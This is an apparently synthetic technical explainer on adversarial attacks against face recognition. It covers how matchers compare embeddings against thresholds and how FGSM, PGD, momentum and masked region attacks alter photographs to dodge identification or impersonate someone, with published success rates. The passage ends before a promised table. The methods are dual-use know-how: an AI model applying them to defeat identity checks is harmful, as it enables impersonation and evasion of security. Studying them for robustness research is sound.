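# Adversarial attacks on face recognition that perturb the whole image or only key facial regions

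## How face recognition compares images and what an attack changes

An adversarial attack on face recognition is a small, deliberate change to a face photograph that makes a recognition system misidentify the person. To a human viewer, the altered photograph usually still shows the same person. Some attacks alter nearly every pixel, while others mainly alter the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth. Both kinds change the numbers that the system computes from a photograph and then uses for comparison.

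Face recognition systems are used for verification and identification. In verification, the system compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person, as a phone does when it compares the person holding it with a stored picture of its owner. In identification, it searches a collection of enrolled people for the closest match, usually by comparing the new photograph with each person's stored one. The new photograph is called the probe, and the stored one is called the gallery image. The face matcher consists of a neural network and a comparison rule, which together decide whether the two images show the same person.

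### From photograph to score

Face recognition software first has to find the face and put it in a standard position. In *AdvFaces*, which introduced an attack of the same name, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) used a detector network called MTCNN to locate five landmarks (the two eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth). Their program then rotated, scaled and shifted each picture to line the landmarks up, and resized the result to 160 by 160 pixels. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that extra alignment raised one well-known matcher's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard test. Alignment also puts the eyes at roughly the same coordinates in every frontal picture, so "the eye region" is a fairly stable block of pixels.

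The network then converts the aligned picture into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) trained a network to produce a 128-number embedding for each photograph. It used triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted the network until the embeddings of the same-person pair were closer together than those of the mixed pair by a set margin. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to sort photographs by identity, with an added penalty that forces a wider angle between different people's embeddings, then removed the sorting layer and kept the 512-number embedding.

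Many matchers compare two embeddings *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the embeddings are more alike. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, with (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the gallery image and (0.8, 0, 0.6) for the probe. Both vectors have length 1, so the score is the sum of the products: 0.48 + 0 + 0 = 0.48. Deb and colleagues used a match threshold of 0.28 for ArcFace, which corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. Since 0.48 is above 0.28, the matcher accepts the pair. Now suppose an attacker leaves the gallery image, network and threshold unchanged but alters the probe slightly, so that its embedding moves to (0.28, 0, 0.96). The score falls to 0.168, and the matcher rejects the pair even though both images show the same person.

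### What a threshold belongs to

The figure of 0.28 comes from counting errors on test photographs. At any threshold, the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person pairs that the matcher accepts, and the true accept rate (TAR) is the share of same-person pairs it accepts. Raising the threshold can only lower both rates, so operators choose a tolerable FAR, find the threshold that produces it, and report the TAR at that threshold.

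*AdvFaces* (Deb and colleagues) uses a FAR of 0.1%, measured on every possible pair of images in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. Nearly all of these roughly 87.5 million pairs show different people, so a FAR of 0.1% still allows some 87,000 wrong matches. *FaceGuard*, a later defence paper from the same group (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020), reports a TAR of 99.82% for ArcFace at that setting without an attack.

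*FaceGuard* puts the ArcFace threshold at 0.36, not 0.28, for the same FAR on the same photographs. This is probably because ArcFace is a training method, and two networks trained with it can give different scores. The threshold affects which attacks count as successful. An altered probe that scores 0.32 against its owner's gallery image is a failed attack under the 2019 threshold of 0.28 but a successful one under the 2020 threshold of 0.36.

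Thresholds transfer even less well between models. In one illustration, Schroff and colleagues separated same-person from different-person pairs at a squared distance of 1.1, where a lower distance means the faces are more alike. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so 1.1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.45, but this converted threshold still applies only to FaceNet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019), which tests commercial algorithms, describes score magnitudes as specific to each algorithm and not comparable across algorithms.

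Deng and colleagues found that the best threshold also shifts with the test photographs, because large differences in pose or age push two pictures of the same person further apart. The mix of people matters too. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets a separate threshold for each algorithm to reach one overall false match rate (its name for FAR), then measures how far the rate departs from that figure by age, sex and region of birth. NIST's 2019 study found that false positive rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to beyond 100. An attacker who wants to pass as someone else may therefore start much nearer the threshold in one group than in another.

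### Why a face matcher is not an ordinary classifier

Much of the early work on adversarial images concerned classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, gives each label a probability, and an attack can lower the probability of the right one. Some face recognition systems work this way, with everyone they will need to recognize already in the training set, but most cannot. *Rediscovering BCE Loss for Uniform Classification* (2024) points out that nobody can collect training photographs of eight billion people, yet users expect a matcher to handle faces that were not in its training set. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) call the fixed-list kind closed-set and the other kind open-set in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition under attack.

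An open-set matcher compares embeddings rather than computing a probability for each identity, so an attack has to move an image's embedding relative to some reference point. To stop Alice from matching herself, an attacker can push the embedding of her altered photograph away from that of the original. To pass her off as Bob, the attacker pulls it towards the embedding of a photograph of Bob. Attacks designed for classifiers need new objectives to do this, and Deb and colleagues rewrote several of these attacks in *FaceGuard*. One geometric attack depends on class probabilities, so the *AdvFaces* experiments required a separate classifier trained on the LFW identities to run it.

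The threshold also makes the outcome all-or-nothing. With a threshold of 0.28, an attack that lowers a score from 0.75 to 0.35 fails, even though it has moved the embedding a long way. Even so, open-set systems seem easier to attack than closed-set systems. Tong and colleagues found them more vulnerable under several types of attack.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An obfuscation attack, sometimes called dodging, stops a person from matching their own gallery image. An impersonation attack makes a person match somebody else's. In the three-number example, suppose a second enrolled person has the embedding (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The original probe scores 0 against it and the altered probe scores 0.60, so one change achieves both goals, but only because of the numbers used in this example. An obfuscation attack can move the embedding away from the original in many directions, while an impersonation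 attack has to move it close to one particular point. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) accordingly describes attacks without a chosen target as easier to carry out.

Researchers usually report a success rate. For obfuscation it is the share of comparisons that fall below the threshold, and for impersonation the share that reach it. Both rates are above zero even without an attack. At the *FaceGuard* setting, 0.18% of genuine pairs fail, and at a FAR of 0.1% about one in a thousand pairs of different people passes.

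The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model and can compute its gradients, which measure how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. An attacker without the model can query the deployed system repeatedly, though Deb and colleagues note that one such method needs at least 1,000 queries to produce a realistic face. The alternative is to attack a substitute model and hope that the altered image also fools the target, which is called transfer. Tong and colleagues stress that no theory guarantees transfer. In their tests, knowing the target's network architecture helped the attacker significantly more than knowing its training data.

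White-box results are best read as a worst case for the defender. Deb and colleagues call the attack in *AdvFaces* semi-white-box because it uses a white-box model only during training and needs no access to the target afterwards.

### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the altered image minus the original. Researchers limit its size with a perturbation budget, which they state in one of several norms. Take four grey pixels, each with brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and two ways of altering them:

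| Change to the four pixels | L0: how many pixels change | L2: square root of the summed squares | L∞: largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Of the two changes, an L∞ budget of 2 allows only the spread-out one, an L0 budget of 1 allows only the concentrated one, and an L2 budget of 4 allows both. The effect grows with image size. A colour image of 160 by 160 pixels holds 76,800 values, and altering all of them by 2 uses the same L2 budget as altering 1% of them by 20. None of these norms depends on position, so moving the changed pixel from a cheek to an eye changes no figure in the table.

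Norms are also a poor guide to what people see, so papers on face attacks often report structural similarity (SSIM) as well. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed it on the assumption that human vision attends mainly to structure. SSIM compares small patches of two images by average brightness (μ), by contrast (the standard deviation σ) and by how far their patterns rise and fall together (the covariance σ_xy):

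$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fractions stable when brightness or contrast is near zero. Averaging over the patches gives one score for the image, and identical images score 1. With the usual constants, brightening all of the four grey pixels by 10 gives a score of 0.995. Raising two by 10 and lowering the other two by 10 gives 0.31, although both changes have the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms. Wang and colleagues showed the same effect by distorting a photograph of boats in five ways with equal mean squared error. A uniform shift in brightness scored 0.99 and heavy JPEG compression 0.69. SSIM is still an estimate, and Wang and colleagues regarded human judgement as the only correct measure for images meant for people to view.

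### Where "every pixel" against "key regions" comes from

The contrast between whole-image and regional attacks is common largely because of two papers by Deb and Jain with different co-authors. *AdvFaces* contrasts its own method, which learns to alter the salient regions of a face, with FGSM and PGD, two standard attacks that follow the target model's gradients in one step and in many steps, respectively. *FaceGuard* makes the distinction more explicitly, stating that FGSM and PGD "perturb every pixel" while two other attacks, AdvFaces and SemanticAdv, change only salient parts of the face, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Kilany and Mahfouz later repeat this wording, though they call the regions "silent", apparently a slip for "salient".

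The contrast between perturbing the whole image and perturbing only key facial regions mixes three things: where the change lies, how the attack limits its size, and whether the attacker computes it afresh for each image or gets it from a trained generator. FGSM and PGD, as these papers use them, spread the change over the whole image, usually under an L∞ budget, and compute it separately for each image. AdvFaces concentrates the change in key facial regions, limits its size with a penalty on its L2 norm, and produces it with a trained generator. If one method transfers better or scores higher on SSIM, any of these three differences could be the reason.

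An attack's location, its size limit, and whether it is computed for one image or many can be chosen separately. Tong and colleagues write the attack with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies the perturbation and so sets which pixels may change. A mask of all ones gives a whole-image attack, and a mask with ones only over the eyes gives a region attack by the same gradient procedure. Their experiments vary both location and size, comparing small L∞-limited changes over the whole face with large changes inside an eyeglass frame or inside stickers covering about 20% of the image. For both kinds of attack, they also compute single perturbations for a whole batch of faces. Testing the effect of location alone would require keeping the size limit and procedure fixed and moving only the mask.

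## How FGSM and PGD come to change every pixel

FGSM and PGD change nearly every pixel because their standard forms limit the L∞ norm of the perturbation. An attack that follows the same gradient under another norm can leave most of the image almost unchanged, so the gradient alone does not spread the change over the face.

### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as an attack on image classifiers. The attacker starts from a loss *J*, a number that rises as the model's output moves towards what the attacker wants. Each pixel has three colour values (red, green and blue), and the gradient gᵢ measures how fast the loss rises when the i-th value increases. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the changes:

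$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Under an L∞ budget of ε, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever happens to the other values. The sum is therefore largest when every term is as large as it can be. That means raising a value by ε where its gradient is positive and lowering it by ε where its gradient is negative:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$$

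Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, so a value in the background moves as far as one in the eye even if its gradient is a thousand times smaller. The few exceptions include values with a gradient of exactly zero, which do not change because sign(0) is 0, as *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) states. Values already at the end of the brightness range may also stay the same, since a fully white pixel cannot get brighter.

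Tiny changes to many values can add up to a large change in the loss. If the gradients have an average size of m over n values, FGSM raises the estimated loss by εmn. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, this grows with the number of values while the L∞ norm stays at ε. Random noise of the same strength is a far weaker attack. A colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If all their gradients were equally large, choosing each sign at random would typically shift the estimated loss by only about εm√n, which is 194 times less.

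The straight-line estimate is exact for some simple models, such as logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. After FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so FGSM's step is the best one only for the straight-line estimate.

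### The norm decides the spread

The same reasoning gives a different perturbation under each norm. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, set out the best first-order steps side by side. Under L∞ the step is ε times the sign of the gradient. Under L2 it is proportional to the gradient itself:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Under L1, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, the whole budget goes to the single value with the largest gradient.

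Take four grey pixels with gradients of 0.8, −0.6, 0.01 and 0. The budgets in this table are such that changing all four pixels by 2 would use up each of them exactly:

| Budget | Best first-order change | Estimated rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 2 | (2, −2, 2, 0) | 2.82 |
| L2 of 4 | (3.2, −2.4, 0.04, 0) | 4.00 |
| L1 of 8 | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 6.40 |

Under L∞, the third pixel contributes 0.02 of the 2.82 rise, less than 1%. Leaving it unchanged would not make the perturbation smaller under this norm, because the largest change would still be 2. Under L2, moving the third pixel by 2 would use budget that produces a much larger rise when applied to the first two. The rises in the last column can't be used to rank the norms, since the L1 attack moves one pixel four times as far as the L∞ budget allows.

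*Understanding Adversarial Training* already noted in 2015 that an L1 limit gives a sparse perturbation, concentrated on the entries with the largest gradients. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant of FGSM that adds the raw gradient instead of its sign, which produces larger local differences. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) give FGSM in both an L∞ and an L2 form in *RobFR*, a set of robustness tests for face recognition. The L2 form still alters every value with a non-zero gradient, but it concentrates the change where the gradient is large.

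The L1 step is less extreme on real images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no value can change by more than 1, so using a full L1 budget of 12 means changing at least 12 values. Croce and Hein calculated that for random images the expected number is more than twice the budget, here more than 24. That is still under 1% of the 3,072 values in the 32-by-32 images they tested. Steps this sparse make slow progress, so their own attack starts by changing a fifth of the values at a time and changes fewer later.

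The L1 norm, like the other norms, ignores pixel position. The few values that an L1 attack changes therefore gather in one facial region, such as the eyes or the mouth, only if the gradients are largest there or the attacker applies a mask.

Changing every value slightly adds up to a large L2 norm. With 37,632 values and ε = 8/255, it comes to:

$$\sqrt{37{,}632}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 6.1$$

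The budgets researchers treat as standard for different norms allow changes of different sizes. Croce and Hein list 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, but changing every value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of 1.7. Comparing an L∞ attack with an L2 attack can therefore mix the effect of how widely the change is spread with the effect of how large it is.

### Many steps: PGD

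Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard multi-step attack. It replaces FGSM's single jump with a series of smaller ones and computes a new gradient before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t}))\right)$$

Here α is the step size, ε is the budget, and Π stands for the projection back into the budget. The attack runs as follows:

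1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every value of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Return any value that is now more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each change to the range from −ε to ε, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) sets out. Values must also stay within the valid brightness range.
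4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In PGD, the step size α and the total perturbation budget ε are separate quantities. Kilany and Mahfouz use one symbol for both in their PGD formula, which, read literally, would make each step as large as the whole budget.

For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2. Suppose a pixel has an original brightness of 100, so that it can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103:

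| Step | Sign of the gradient | After the move | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 5 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 6 | − | 104 | 104 |
| 7 | + | 106 | 106 |

The pixel ends 6 above its original brightness, inside the limit of 8. Its gradient changed sign at step 5 because the other pixels had moved too, and raising this one no longer helped the attack. A pixel can also stop short of the limit without a change of sign. If it starts at 93 and moves up at every step, seven steps of 2 take it only to 107. With a uniform random start, one value in eight begins too low to reach the upper limit in seven steps.

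PGD therefore changes the whole image, but unevenly. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full ε, while PGD moves some of them by less. At the same ε, PGD's perturbation normally has a smaller L2 norm than FGSM's, even though PGD is the stronger attack.

An older multi-step version, iterative FGSM, starts from the original image. If it takes T steps of size ε/T, the total change cannot exceed the budget ε, so it needs no projection. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD needs projection because it starts at a random point and its step size can be chosen freely.

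The random start seems to matter little to the result when the loss compares the model's output with a fixed label. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at very different perturbations but similar final losses, and the loss levelled off after a few steps. Yang and colleagues also found that PGD and the basic iterative method, which has no random start, performed similarly on face matchers.

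More PGD steps can still strengthen an attack on a model trained to resist it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on images altered by PGD, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

### Adding momentum

Iterative attacks can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even though a better perturbation exists further away. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, addressed this with momentum FGSM, which keeps a running total *v* of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

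$$v_{t+1} = \mu\, v_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^t)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(v_{t+1})$$

The running total starts at zero, and the factor μ sets how much of it carries over from one step to the next. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps an unusually large one from dominating the total. With μ = 0, the method becomes iterative FGSM.

If a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 3, 2 and −1 in some small unit, iterative FGSM moves the pixel up, up and down. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5 and 4, so momentum FGSM moves it up all three times. Momentum reduces back-and-forth movement, but the norm still determines how large each value's step is. Taking the sign gives every value the same step size, while an L2 version that Dong and colleagues also describe makes the steps proportional to the running total.

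In white-box attacks on Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images, while iterative FGSM and momentum FGSM both succeeded on 100%. Momentum could not improve on the iterative method's perfect score, but its main purpose was to make attacks transfer better to other models.

### Losses for a face matcher

Against an open-set face matcher, the attacker builds the loss from the similarity between embeddings. Let f(x) be the embedding of image x, r a second photograph of the same person, and b a photograph of the person to be impersonated. The two losses, both of which the attacker tries to raise, are:

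$$J_{\text{obfuscation}}(x') = -\cos\big(f(x'), f(r)\big)$$

$$J_{\text{impersonation}}(x') = \cos\big(f(x'), f(b)\big)$$

The FGSM, PGD and momentum formulas then work as before. Yang and colleagues use the squared distance between embeddings of length 1 instead of cosine similarity. Since the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, its gradient is the cosine gradient multiplied by −2. An obfuscation attack that raises the distance therefore takes the same sign steps as one that lowers the similarity.

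Neither loss includes the match threshold, which only determines whether the attack has moved the score far enough. In their tests, Yang and colleagues also measure success against the second photograph, which assumes that the attacker has the exact gallery image. An attacker with only another photograph of the same person would have to rely on its embedding being close to the gallery image's.

### Why comparing a probe with itself fails

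For obfuscation, FGSM fails if the loss pushes the altered probe x′ away from the original probe x instead of from a second photograph. That loss is −cos(f(x′), f(x)). At the start x′ and x are the same image, so their similarity is 1, the highest possible value. The slope of a smooth function is zero at its maximum, so every gradient is zero. FGSM multiplies ε by sign(0), which is 0, and returns the original photograph unchanged.

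Suppose that changing one pixel by d gives a similarity of 1 − 0.01d². The slope is −0.02d, which is zero at d = 0, so the gradient there gives no direction for changing the pixel. If a random start puts the pixel at d = 3, the similarity is 0.91 and the slope is −0.06, so raising the pixel further lowers the similarity. From d = −3, lowering the pixel further has the same effect.

More steps do not help an attack that starts at the original image, because each new gradient is also zero. Momentum FGSM would have to divide zero by zero. In practice, rounding errors may leave tiny non-zero gradients. The sign function turns these into full-sized steps in more or less arbitrary directions, and the result is little better than random noise.

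The problem also occurs outside face recognition. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a training method that looks for the small perturbation that most changes a model's output. The difference between the outputs with and without the perturbation is smallest when the perturbation is zero, so its first derivative there is zero. The method therefore estimates the best direction from gradients taken a short distance away.

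When an obfuscation attack compares a face image with itself, the similarity is already at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero. Attackers can avoid this in two simple ways. They can use PGD's random start, which moves the image off the maximum before the first gradient is computed, or they can compare the image with a second photograph of the same person. The second photograph normally has a somewhat different embedding, so its similarity to the probe is below 1 and the gradient is not zero. A weak FGSM result for obfuscation can therefore reflect the choice of loss, and readers can learn little about the matcher from it unless the researchers state which comparison they used.

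### White-box results on face verification

In the thesis *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) compared FGSM and PGD on a face matcher that used an InceptionResnetV1 network and cosine similarity. The attacks altered the first photograph of each pair and left the second fixed, which avoids the zero-gradient problem. The test used 200 same-person pairs and 200 different-person pairs, all of which the matcher had judged correctly before the attack. PGD took seven steps of size ε/7.

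The thesis measures ε on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, so 0.010 is only about 1.3 of the usual 255 grey levels. The percentages show how many decisions each attack reversed:

| ε | Grey levels | Obfuscation, FGSM | Obfuscation, PGD | Impersonation, FGSM | Impersonation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.3 | 6.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.004 | 0.5 | 14.5% | 16.5% | 29.0% | 32.5% |
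| 0.006 | 0.8 | 22.5% | 27.5% | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| 0.008 | 1.0 | 31.5% | 39.0% | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| 0.010 | 1.3 | 39.5% | 49.5% | 72.0% | 82.5% |

Over both kinds of pair, FGSM succeeded in 55.75% of cases at the largest budget and PGD in 66.00%. At the smallest budget, their success rates differed by only one percentage point. This fits the straight-line approximation behind FGSM, which is accurate close to the original image and gets worse further away. Mądry and colleagues had similarly found that, at small budgets, FGSM attacks on classifiers often produced nearly the same images as PGD.

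Impersonation succeeded more often than obfuscation at every budget, although Vakhshiteh and colleagues describe attacks without a chosen target as easier, and Yang and colleagues call impersonation generally harder. The match threshold probably explains much of the difference, and Mahmoudifar also suggests that same-person pairs started further from it. The threshold was 0.227, while the average similarity before the attack was 0.607 for same-person pairs and −0.009 for different-person pairs. Obfuscation therefore had to lower the score by 0.38 on average, while impersonation had to raise it by only 0.24.

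That threshold is lenient. It balances false accepts against false rejects, and on the test photographs it gave a FAR of 8.3%, far above the 0.1% in the work of Deb and colleagues. A higher, stricter threshold would make impersonation harder and obfuscation easier.

The smallest budgets also allow only changes that are too small for an ordinary image file to store. Saving the attacked face with 256 brightness levels would round a change of 0.3 levels to zero. A change of 1.3 levels would become 1, so FGSM at ε = 0.010 would probably do about as well as at 0.008. The attacks also started from face crops the software had already aligned, so the results cover the network and the comparison but not face detection.

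At larger budgets, white-box attacks succeed almost every time. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, Li and Shao (2025) ran momentum FGSM on 3,000 pairs of LFW photographs, using ten steps of 1.2/255 and a budget of 8/255, about six times the largest in Mahmoudifar's test. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases for both obfuscation and impersonation on FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. With half that budget, it succeeded in 99.17% of cases for obfuscation and 100% for impersonation on MobileFace, a small network. White-box success rates this close to 100% make it hard to tell whether one attack is better than another.

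## Gradient attacks confined to chosen facial regions

FGSM and PGD become region attacks when the attacker multiplies each update by a mask *M* of ones and zeros. The masked versions are:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, M \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, M \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t}))\right)$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each value in one grid by the value at the same position in the other. The attacker still computes the gradient for the whole image, then discards the part outside the region. In the earlier example of four grey pixels with gradients of 0.8, −0.6, 0.01 and 0, unmasked FGSM with ε = 2 raised the estimated loss by 2.82. If the mask excludes the second pixel, the change becomes (2, 0, 2, 0) and the estimated loss rises by only 1.62.

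PGD's random start also needs the mask. Otherwise, pixels outside the region keep their initial random changes, because the later masked steps don't update them and the projection only reduces changes larger than ε.

Masking the gradient and erasing the unwanted changes afterwards give the same result with FGSM, which takes a single step, but not with attacks that take many steps. In *Phantom*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an obfuscation attack to protect photographs from face recognition and face-swapping software. The attack took 200 steps and could change each value by at most 16 grey levels. When they masked the gradient at every step, a search with the altered photograph failed to return the original as the best match 84.6% of the time, compared with 73.1% when they applied the mask only at the end. A likely reason is that the changes inside the face had developed together with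 changes elsewhere, which the late mask then removed.

In the same test, an attack on the whole rectangle around the face reached 85.8%, so leaving out the rest of the rectangle made little difference. An attack on everything except the face reached 0%.

A mask can also hold values between 0 and 1, or above 1, which gives each region its own perturbation limit. *AEGIS* (2025), an attack that protects three-dimensional facial avatars, multiplies its base limit, ε, by 1.3 for the eyes, 1.2 for the nose, 0.7 for the skin and 0.4 for the scalp. This allows larger changes to the eyes and nose while still letting the attack alter the skin and scalp. The multipliers came from a comparison of six settings on only ten people, so they are weak evidence about the best balance between regions.

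### Where the mask comes from

Many region attacks start from facial landmarks. A common detector places 68 points along the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, and the attacker fills in a shape drawn through some of them. *Improved Facial Mask-Based Adversarial Attack for Deep Face Recognition Models* (Wang, 2024) uses convex hulls, the smallest shapes without dents that contain the chosen points. *A Momentum-Based Local Face Adversarial Example Generation Algorithm* (Lang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) draws an outline through the eyebrows, the bridge of the nose and the upper ends of the jawline. In its example, the resulting eye region covers 17.8% of the pixels, compared with 81.3% for a mask of the whole face.

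Kim and colleagues instead used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as skin, nose, hair or another part. Their attack protected less well and changed the image more visibly when any facial part was missing from the segmentation, for example because something covered it.

Landmarks and segmentation follow the anatomy of the face, whichever model the attacker targets. A saliency map instead estimates how much each pixel matters to a particular model. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, computed one for impersonation from *K* face matchers:

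$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\nabla_x \cos\big(f_k(x), f_k(b)\big)\right|$$

Here x is the attacker's photograph, b is the photograph of the person to be impersonated, and f_k gives the embedding from the k-th matcher. The attack keeps a chosen percentage of pixels with the highest saliency values, adds a landmark outline of the face, then slightly enlarges the combined mask and softens its edges. The success rate was 77.5% with the saliency map alone, 87.5% with the landmark outline alone, 91.0% with both, and 88.5% when the full image was edited.

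These figures come from a single target matcher and a random subset of one celebrity photo dataset. The attack edits faces with a diffusion model, an image generator, and sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. The comparison therefore shows how the choice of mask affects that generator, and masked PGD could behave differently.

The gradient in a saliency map describes the response to a tiny change, which may not predict the response to a large one well. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a search that tests larger changes. The search starts with a random mask, uses it to combine the photograph with random noise, and adjusts the mask by signed gradient steps to move the embedding as far as possible from the original. Two further loss terms favour smooth masks without sharp edges.

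Some masks select regions for reasons that have little to do with identity. *Attribute-Guided Encryption with Facial Texture Masking* (2023) confines PGD to edges, textured areas and hair because people notice changes there less than on smooth skin. A mask can also follow the shape of an accessory, such as a pair of glasses, even if changing other parts of the face would affect the score more.

### What confinement costs

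Excluding pixels throws away part of the gradient, so the remaining ones have to change more. Suppose the region contains a fraction ρ of the image's *n* values. Let *s* be its share of the gradient's L1 mass, which is the sum of the absolute gradients:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \in R}|g_i|}{\sum_{i}|g_i|}$$

Whole-image FGSM raises the estimated loss by ε times the total gradient mass. The region attack has only the share *s* to work with, so to achieve the same rise it needs a budget of:

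$$\varepsilon_R = \frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

The whole-image perturbation has an L2 norm of ε√n. The region attack changes ρn values by ε/s each, so its L2 norm is:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\sqrt{\rho n} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\rho}}{s}$$

Confining the attack to a region therefore multiplies the perturbation's L2 norm by √ρ/*s*, so it is smaller than in the whole-image attack only when *s* exceeds √ρ. For example, a region with 20% of the pixels needs about 45% of the gradient mass to break even, which means its average gradient must be 2.2 times the average for the whole image.

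For a colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels and a whole-image budget of 8/255, the L2 norm is about 6.1. The table shows what a region with 20% of the pixels would need under three illustrative values of *s*:

| Region's share of the gradient mass | Budget needed | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40/255 | 13.6 |
| 0.45 | 17.8/255 | 6.1 |
| 0.80 | 10/255 | 3.4 |

In the top row, the gradient in the region is no stronger than average. The attack alters one fifth of the pixels but changes each one five times as much, which more than doubles the L2 norm. In the bottom row, the region contains most of the gradient, and the L2 norm falls by nearly half.

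Whether a region attack is smaller or larger than the whole-image version can depend on the norm, so an author can truthfully describe the same attack either way. Confinement always reduces L0, the number of changed pixels, and always raises L∞ unless the gradient outside the region is zero. It multiplies L1 by ρ/s, so an above-average gradient in the region is enough to reduce that norm.

The possible saving in L2 also depends on starting from a sign attack. An L2 attack already changes each pixel in proportion to the gradient there, so confining it to any region can only reduce its first-order effect at a given L2 budget.

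Concentrating the perturbation did help in *CAMERAS* (2021), which introduced a saliency method for image classifiers. It let PGD's perturbation grow freely in salient regions and restricted it elsewhere. Against a ResNet-50 classifier of everyday objects, this cut the perturbation norm by 56.5% on average while the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer stayed at 99.99%. If the 56.5% refers to the L2 norm, the formula would give the same reduction for a region with 10% of the pixels and about 73% of the gradient mass. Gradients on faces may not be this concentrated.

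The formula is least reliable for small regions with weak gradients, where it calls for large changes. A change of 40 grey levels may take the image far beyond the range where the straight-line estimate holds. Pixel values are also capped at 255, so a value of 230 can rise by only 25. A region may have too little influence to move the score across the match threshold, even though the formula gives a finite budget for any *s* above zero. Recomputing the gradient at each step, as PGD does, helps account for the curvature of the loss but doesn't remove the limits on brightness.

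### Tests with landmark outlines

Wang compared whole-image FGSM with FGSM and iterative FGSM inside the landmark outline. The target was a ResNet-50 network that identified people in CASIA-FaceV5, a set of face photographs. The iterative attack took ten steps of ε/10. The paper's "success rate" is the share of attacked images that the network still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

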